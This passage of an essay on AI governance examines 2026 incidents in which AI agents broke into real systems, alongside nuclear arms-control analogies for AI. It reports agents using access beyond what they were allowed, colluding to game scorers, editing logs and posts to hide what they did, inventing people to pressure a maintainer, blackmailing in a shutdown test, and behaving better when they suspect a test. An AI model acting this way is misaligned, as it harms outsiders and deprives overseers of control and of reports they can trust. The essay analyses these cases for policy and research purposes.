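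An experiment could separate these explanations. Before an exercise, researchers would randomly give half the players a short briefing that presents AI as an instrument of state power. The other half would read about the same AI abilities with no mention of whose purposes they serve. A briefing about rogue agents would be a poor comparison because it would suggest the answer to the players. Everyone would then see the same records of an unexplained cyberattack, without a list of suspects, and write down who or what might be responsible before discussing it.

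This wouldn't take many people. Suppose 60 per cent of players would normally include an AI system acting on its own among their suspects, and the tool briefing cuts this to 30 per cent. With about 40 players in each group, researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is 80 players, fewer than RAND recruited for its exercises on biological weapons. If the two groups gave similar answers, however, the framing might still cause the omission, since reading a two-page briefing is a much weaker influence than spending twenty years in the profession.

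Researchers could study the field itself by using the July intrusion, which gave every security scholar the same new evidence at the same time. They would sort scholars by whether their work before the intrusion treated AI as a tool, then count how many in each group go on to write about misaligned AI systems. The sorting has to use earlier work because anyone who now writes about a misaligned AI system has, almost by definition, already stopped treating it purely as a tool.

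If scholars had only been waiting for evidence, those who had treated AI as a tool and those who hadn't should take up the omitted topic at about the same rate. If the framing was holding scholars back, the first group should be slower, even when both have similar training and funding. If the main obstacle was expertise, scholars with technical training or computer science co-authors should move first, whether or not they had treated AI as a tool. Academic journals often take more than a year to publish an article, so a useful comparison probably won't be possible before 2028.

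## Whether AI systems act against their operators' intentions

Scholars can learn something about the tool framing from the July intrusion only if they can work out why it happened. When an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for, there are three possible explanations. Its operator may have been careless, perhaps by giving it access it didn't need. The agent may have malfunctioned, like a satnav that sends a lorry down a footpath because its map is out of date. Or it may have pursued a goal that its operator didn't want.

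Operator carelessness, a malfunction and an unwanted goal should each leave different evidence. If the operator was careless, investigators should find skipped precautions, warnings that nobody followed up, or instructions loose enough to permit what the agent did. If the agent malfunctioned, giving it correct information should fix the problem, just as a satnav stops sending cars down a footpath once its map is corrected. An agent with an unwanted goal should carry on even with correct information, try another method if the first is blocked, and perhaps hide what it did. The strongest evidence of such a goal would be the agent sacrificing part of its assigned task for something else.

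Carelessness often accompanies one of the other two, because it explains how an agent was able to do harm but not why the agent did it.

To investigate an incident, AI researchers can take its record, change a piece of evidence, and run the same model again from that point as often as they like. Anthropic did this with its own incidents in the summer of 2026 and ended up withdrawing its first explanation.

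### Anthropic's second opinion

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three it found, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and had told the model that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had misunderstood each other.

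Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the hosting site removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

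At first Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had acted on wrong information that Anthropic gave them, which sounds like carelessness followed by malfunction. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also called it a malfunction.

On 9 September Anthropic published the results of its reruns, along with a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. The three models from the original cases turned out to differ a good deal:

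- Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. That looks like a malfunction that better information could largely correct.
- The research model had stopped in the original run, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic had cited its restraint in July as a reason for cautious optimism, and some of that restraint was evidently luck.
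- Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, although it became more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Having a task to finish seems to have biased how the model interpreted the evidence, always toward conclusions that let it continue.

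Anthropic now calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and counts both as misalignment. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. But a goal includes what one is willing to give up for it. In terms of Goldfarb and Lindsay's convoy example, Mythos 5 put the right weight on hitting the target but far too little on avoiding hitting somebody else.

Anthropic is judging its own product and has a strong incentive to prefer "reckless" to a worse description. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the same incidents with access to the company's records and staff.

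### Hugging Face, with more evidence

OpenAI's own findings about July, published in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contain evidence for all three explanations.

There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models in training, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't grasp the significance. Testing resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July, but OpenAI's security staff didn't notice until 19 July. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its public models could cut the tendency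 to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The agents were also badly mistaken about how they would be scored. Many had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read a description of the test online and concluded that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check, and the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Better information would have corrected their mistake about the scorer, but not their willingness to attack another company's systems for a better score.

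METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to alter the logs of their own actions, though they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

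Some agents also neglected their assigned tasks. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", meaning that it was now working for the group. A few deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, a sacrifice that carelessness or malfunction does not explain well. Scholars of distributed agency would add that much of the plan emerged from the agents' interactions rather than from any single agent. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead when another agent, which had no more authority than it did, posted "GO". Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

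OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the agents probed more and more for things they weren't supposed to reach, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. They then took a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model OpenAI had tried could solve. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

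An instrumentalist can rightly say that people were responsible, because they designed the rewards and chose the impossible tasks. But nobody at OpenAI chose what the models learned, and a more secure test would have contained the models' behaviour without changing what they were trying to do.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent evidence therefore covers a single week, while by OpenAI's account the message boards went back to May and the agents were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July. The investigators also had no remit to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

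### A British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month, when on 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

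In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July.

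AISI admits to some carelessness. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and it hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. The edited posts suggest an unwanted goal, or at least an unwanted willingness to deceive. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

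The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits because a genie in a story does grant the wish, but by means the wisher would have forbidden if they had thought of them. It also shows why the dispute over whether these systems are tools is so hard to end, because the goal comes from the user but the disregard for everything else doesn't.

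### Ordinary tasks

All of these agents were taking hacking tests, so a defender of the tool framing can say they did more or less what their operators asked. Incidents during other kinds of work are harder to dismiss this way.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It was doing health research at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that it bypassed access controls. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

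The government didn't learn of the breach until September. Albanese then described it in a speech at the United Nations, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that show officials in Canberra were worried and made slow progress themselves.

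The agent's reasoning would help explain the breach. If it mistook the restricted files for public ones, it malfunctioned. If it recognised the barrier and looked for a way round it to get better data, it was behaving like the agents in July, but on a task unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic reported a stranger case on 9 October. It had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but not to fill in forms. Carelessness explains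 most of this. The invented sighting looks like a malfunction, and nothing suggests that the tip was a deliberate attempt to mislead the inquiry.

The same report covered Claude models that worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. This happened in tests and in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In most cases the model bypassed a restriction when it should have stopped, which is harder to blame on a gap in the instructions. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

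While investigating the July intrusion, OpenAI found a smaller case that also began with ordinary work. It had asked an agent to recreate a software package, and the agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Beforehand, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed. That doubt makes the case harder to explain as a malfunction, because an agent that had simply misunderstood the task would have had no reason to question it.

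| Incident | Harm found | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, January to July | Stolen credentials, access to company data, malicious code on 15 systems | Up to about seven months before Anthropic noticed |
| Medicare portal, June | Access to non-public files | About three months before the government knew |
| Hugging Face, July | Some private data and credentials taken; accounts on four other services accessed | 11 days from renewed internet access to OpenAI's alert |
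| AISI's hacking test, July | None | About three days before AISI noticed |
| False police tip, July | One message, which the police treated as spam | About two months before the police knew |

A list of incidents can't show how common they are. Anthropic's wider search comes closest to providing a rate. It covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad as its four hacking cases. This is reassuring, but most of the records come from work in which an agent had little chance to harm an outsider.

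The official responses mostly support the attribution argument, that every AI system has an owner to hold to account, since Albanese knew whom to call. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face went to the FBI before anyone knew the source of its intrusion. Neither the FBI nor Albanese could have acted against the right owner until OpenAI identified itself.

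### Tests that models recognise

Researchers can also test for unwanted goals by creating situations in which a model could achieve one only by misbehaving. In a 2025 test, Anthropic told a model that it was about to be shut down and let it discover that the person responsible was having an affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, released later that year, in none. Anthropic attributed the blackmail to stories about evil AI in its training data.

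Anthropic didn't trust the drop to zero. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and had probably recognised them as tests even when it didn't say so.

Anthropic built tests based on the 2026 incidents, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

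If a model recognises tests, results like these can make it look better behaved than it is. Imagine a model that suspects a test in 96 runs out of 100. It misbehaves in one of those 96 and in two of the other four. The testers would see three bad runs in 100, but in real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, it would misbehave about half the time.

Tests could also overstate the harm a model would do in real use. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A model might be reckless because it thinks nothing is real, and such a model would behave better outside the test. But this is limited reassurance, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model called the real internet a simulation when doing so let it continue.

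Models have shown goals beyond their assigned task more clearly in tests than in the incidents. Researchers at Anthropic describe controlled case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. The incidents show that agents will use forbidden means, and in July some agents adopted one another's goals. None of these agents is known to have tried to copy itself to safety or keep running after its task was over.

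### Why the harm was small

The harm was small partly because alert people stopped the agents. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several of its cases, and it had no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release hadn't indicated misalignment this severe.

When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack, they missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. But live monitors that can block actions did reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and the filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three original attacks.

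On this record, critics of the tool framing were right that AI systems depart from their instructions outside the laboratory, sometimes knowingly and during ordinary work, but its defenders were right that the harm has been small and that owners could stop their systems once they noticed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training. The agents failed two of the conditions for being an instrument, because they did not follow their holders' intentions or stay where their holders had put them, but they met another because people could still correct them.

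Which of these facts deserves more weight depends on how fast the systems are improving. If progress stalled, next year's agents would resemble this year's, and a record of minor damage would be a decent guide to them. If the agents become more capable, the harm might stay small, provided it was small because they were well behaved or well guarded. But if it was small because their deceptions couldn't yet fool a careful maintainer, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

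METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles in well under a year. Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to worse accidents, but if the damage from a typical departure from operators' intentions doubled every six months, departures would have to become four times rarer each year to keep the total damage constant. A fall from 80 to 30 per cent, like the one in Anthropic's hacking exercise, would not be enough if it took a year. That fall may also not reflect how the models behave when they don't suspect a test. The best way to find out would be to examine records of ordinary use, which the companies hold.

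## Whether arms control and nonproliferation methods fit AI

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet in July, although it owned the machines they ran on. A treaty on advanced AI would require governments to find out what was happening on a rival's machines, with much less access. Most ideas for doing this come from nuclear arms control, because rival governments have spent decades learning to check one another's nuclear arsenals.

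### What nuclear agreements assume

Nuclear agreements make five assumptions about the thing they control:

- Governments can count it.
- They can tell it apart from civilian goods.
- They can deny it to others by guarding a scarce input.
- They can check by inspection that nobody is cheating.
- It stays under its holder's command.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, relied mostly on the scarcity of the raw materials for bombs, such as uranium. An international organisation would control these materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed for political rather than technical reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two explanations. One is that it failed because of the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and manoeuvring in domestic politics. The other is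 that the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those other members don't divert material from civilian nuclear programmes. This works because inspectors can weigh plutonium and enriched uranium. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might need. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

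In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), the nuclear specialist Ankit Panda and his co-author James McKeon say that people writing about AI often treat the IAEA's work and arms control as the same thing. The IAEA looks inside a country for signs that a civilian programme has turned military. In arms control, rivals that both have the weapons check that neither exceeds an agreed limit. They may send inspectors into each other's facilities, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, or monitor each other from a distance, as with the sensors for the nuclear test ban.

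Inspection caused the most trouble in 1963, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to go and look. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical estimates. Every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

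American opponents of a complete ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

Governments have had less reason to argue about whether a weapon's holder controls it. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, and coded locks stop most people from arming one. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, but each could decide for itself what precautions it needed, and the agreement provided for no inspections.

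### Forty-three studies of the analogy

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, set out to review everything that scholars have learned about governing AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations, which left 43. Her criteria probably favour scholars who find the comparison useful, since those who think it mistaken have less reason to work through a nuclear case in detail.

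Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that AI developers can't put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to give them time.
- **Strategy between rival states.** Some of these studies adapt nuclear deterrence, and others would control AI chips as governments control uranium.
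- **International institutions and agreements.** Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress how badly the model fits.
- **Safety regulation at home.** Several borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, under which an operator has to show that a risk is below a set limit.

Many critics think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for arms control and nonproliferation methods to help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a policy based on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology.

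Hatz answers that many uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability. People can also learn from it which methods to avoid because they failed, and that governments once seriously discussed handing their most powerful weapon to an international body. Finding out that a nuclear method won't work for AI is also useful.

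That is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because the analogy counts as a success whether or not the methods transfer. The comparison may also lead people to overlook the possibility that AI might disobey its holder. Hatz lists the differences that scholars raise most often: AI is software, it advances quickly, private companies lead it, it is hard to monitor, and there is no consensus about its risks. A few of the 43 works, including Ord's, do discuss keeping AI under control, but the absence of disobedience from Hatz's list suggests that it is not a standard objection to the analogy.

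### The dead zone

Governments agreed on inspections for nuclear power stations but not for biological laboratories. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain such differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

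Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated into industry and the armed forces. Arms control is easier when only one of these conditions holds. Ships and aircraft are everywhere, but an outsider can usually recognise a warship. Nuclear technology takes more checking, but it sits in its own buildings, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns very little about the host's tanks. A fermenter presents both problems, because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. Inspectors would have to look closely to learn anything about its use, and they would then see much more than the host agreed to show.

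AI may also put other weapons in the dead zone. A warship with no crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could look just like an automated cargo ship. A drone network that monitors crops could switch to scouting for an army.

How a technology is deployed also affects whether its military and civilian uses can be told apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Then the armed forces moved their missiles into hardened silos in remote places to protect them from attack, while the space agencies kept big liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because these could lift more. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither the armed forces nor the space agencies had made their decision for the sake of arms control.

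Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military AI easy to recognise, for example by requiring a cryptographic watermark, special chips or separate networks. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since restrictions on chips didn't stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models.

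They think the cartel could work only if a secret lead does not last long, cheating does not bring a large advantage, and the rules do not expose secrets that would weaken a member. Anyone who expects AI to give its first owner lasting dominance will deny that the first two conditions hold.

A simpler problem is that a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want them identified, just as a uniform identifies soldiers but not spies. To catch an unmarked military system, inspectors would have to examine civilian ones, which would require the intrusive searches that the marks were meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe can reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting safeguards.

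The cartel would help only a little with systems that disobey. Its standards might include safety features and decisions that people can audit, which should make some failures easier to catch. But the standards would apply to military AI, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were civilian.

### Counting computing power

Because software is hard to inspect, many proposals rely on measuring the computing power used to train it. Training requires specialised chips that few companies can make.

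Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare any training run of 10²⁵ operations or more. The largest runs are now bigger than this, but the round number makes the arithmetic easy. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. A thousand chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁷, so the run takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

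A secret 290-day training run on 1,000 chips would be quite hard to hide. If researchers found a method that produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same chips would finish in 29 days. Someone hiding a run could instead use 100 chips for 290 days, so anyone counting chips would have to find clusters a tenth of the size.

Shorter runs also make inspections less effective. Suppose inspectors turn up unannounced at random times and always recognise a forbidden run when they see one. The chance that at least one visit falls during the run is 1 − e^(−*nt*), where *n* is the average number of visits a year and *t* is the length of the run in years. With the two numbers from 1963, this gives:

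| Visits a year | 290-day run | 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 21% |
| 7 | More than 99% | 43% |

Either side's number would have been good enough for the long run, and neither is for the short one. Inspectors would need 70 visits a year to be as sure of catching the 29-day run as they were of catching the 290-day run with seven. (The 1963 inspections were different, because seismographs would have suggested where to look.)

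Worse, the new run isn't forbidden. It uses only 10²⁴ operations, so nobody has to declare it. Governments could lower the threshold tenfold, but they would then have to monitor many more ordinary projects. They would also have to know about the new method, which a laboratory has good reason to keep secret.

Daley therefore regards a threshold as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. He adds that a model can gain new abilities after training by using more computation on each answer. Warning also has to come early, because a monitor who discovers a forbidden run after its owner has copied the finished model can no longer prevent anything. The comparison between chips and uranium fails partly because a model can be sent over the internet, while a bomb can't. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

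Some kinds of limit would still work as training methods become more efficient. Companies at the frontier generally use efficiency gains to train stronger models on all the chips they have, so inspectors who watch the largest data centres would still be watching most of the strongest models. They would be much less successful at permanently keeping a given ability from everyone else. A limit on computing power is therefore better suited to slowing the leaders than to nonproliferation.

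Several studies are fairly optimistic about verification. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* made pessimistic assumptions and still found that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, including Jeffrey Ding, 2026) describes methods based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and notes that some are much more mature than others.

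Daley worries that better monitoring could make agreement harder. The software that spots a secret training run could also use the same data to work out how fast a country can mobilise its chips, or how a laboratory schedules its experiments. A government that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will be less certain of its compliance, and politicians who dislike the treaty will demand more inspections, which will make the first government more afraid of spying. Daley wants monitoring systems that report whether a country is complying and can be proven to reveal little else, but says nobody knows whether these would withstand a determined state.

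### Threatening one another's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a treaty to halt AI would not hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and no government could check that its rivals had stopped. The paper instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries deter each other by threatening sabotage. If a country seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate all the others, its rivals would disable the project. Since every country would expect this, none would try to build such a system.

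Rivals might first spy on an AI developer, then secretly sabotage its work by tampering with its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and eventually missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues believe countries are already exposed to such sabotage because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

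They think the arrangement would need active maintenance. They recommend that governments explain in advance which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and AI systems might carry them out, reporting only whether a site complied.

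The inspections matter more than their place at the end of the list suggests. If a country's rivals can't tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots, they may attack either, and the country gains little by restraint. MAIM therefore needs much of the verification that a halt would need, and Hendrycks and colleagues object to a halt mainly because that verification is lacking. Espionage could supply some of it, probably more than a treaty's inspectors would, though spies also make mistakes.

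Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a country could make itself vulnerable on purpose. The superpowers were vulnerable to each other's missiles mainly because missiles are physically hard to stop, and neither liked being vulnerable. American AI is spread over many sites and belongs to several private companies, so leaving enough of it exposed to reassure China would be difficult physically and politically. Mueller also warns that an attack on a rival's AI could look like preparation for war, and that small secret attacks can grow into large open ones.

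James Fearon's argument in the same volume weakens the motive for sabotage. If even a superintelligence couldn't disarm a nuclear-armed country, falling behind in AI doesn't threaten that country's survival, and bombing a data centre to avoid falling behind would be reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute his premise and list ways AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers.

It is also unclear when a rival should attack, because AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a nuclear test happens on a particular day. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, but people still chose most of the research problems. Hendrycks and colleagues are most alarmed by AI research that runs without any people, and an outside rival might not know when a company had reached that point. If better methods allowed the project to run on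 100 chips, the rival might not find it at all.

### Whether holders control what they hold

Even a flawless nonproliferation treaty that restricted advanced AI to a few trusted companies and government institutes in July 2026 would not have prevented AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute from acting against outsiders without permission. All three organizations would surely have been among those allowed to have the technology.

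Limiting the number of holders would still reduce the danger. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10 per cent with five holders and 64 per cent with fifty. But a nonproliferation treaty doesn't change each holder's 2 per cent risk, which depends on the systems and the people who run them.

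MAIM partly addresses the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give a second reason for sabotage, the risk that a rival will lose control of its AI, so the threat of sabotage might deter reckless projects as well as ambitious ones. They think people who let AI research run entirely by itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But sabotage has to come before the system escapes, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies elsewhere. Sabotage might also backfire, because corrupting training data to make a model useless could instead produce a capable model that behaves badly.

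The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, made the proposal that addresses control most directly, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, without exempting anyone for being trustworthy. People would keep the AI they already had. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, including extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence.

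In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for something milder, an option to slow or pause the most advanced work so that alignment research could catch up. Its main concern is that AI systems might start to build their own successors, and that the occasional misalignment in today's models could then get worse with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also acknowledges that a credible pause would need rules for what starts and ends it and who decides.

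The hardest part of an AI pause could be ending it. Inspectors can confirm that a training run did not take place, or that a company carried out the tests it promised, but they can't yet confirm that a powerful model will do what its holder wants, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A halt is therefore easier to verify than a rule permitting only controllable systems, though such a rule is closer to what most people want.

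Nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, offers some useful precedents for AI. Regulators license a reactor only after the operator has made a case that it is safe, and one of the studies in Hatz's review recommends the same for AI. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to tell one another promptly about nuclear accidents whose effects might cross borders. A similar agreement for AI would not require counting chips or trusting a rival's intentions, but it would depend on developers noticing their own accidents.

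Most discussions of AI and nuclear weapons use "human control" in a narrow sense. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It argues that the usual promise of a "human in the loop" is necessary but too vague, because governments haven't agreed what it means or how to enforce it. It also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. These are good precautions against nuclear escalation, but they wouldn't stop a misaligned system from causing harm in other ways.

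### The argument in 2026

In 2026 many of the calls for AI arms control came from the companies that build AI, whereas governments and scientists led the calls for arms control for most of the nuclear age. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) said Anthropic was right to give its warning but had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

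Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argued that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without needing futuristic tools. This would avoid much of the difficulty of counting chips, because an auditor inside a laboratory could see what a training run was for. But it would also expose the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to protect. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think outsiders could audit limits on frontier development.

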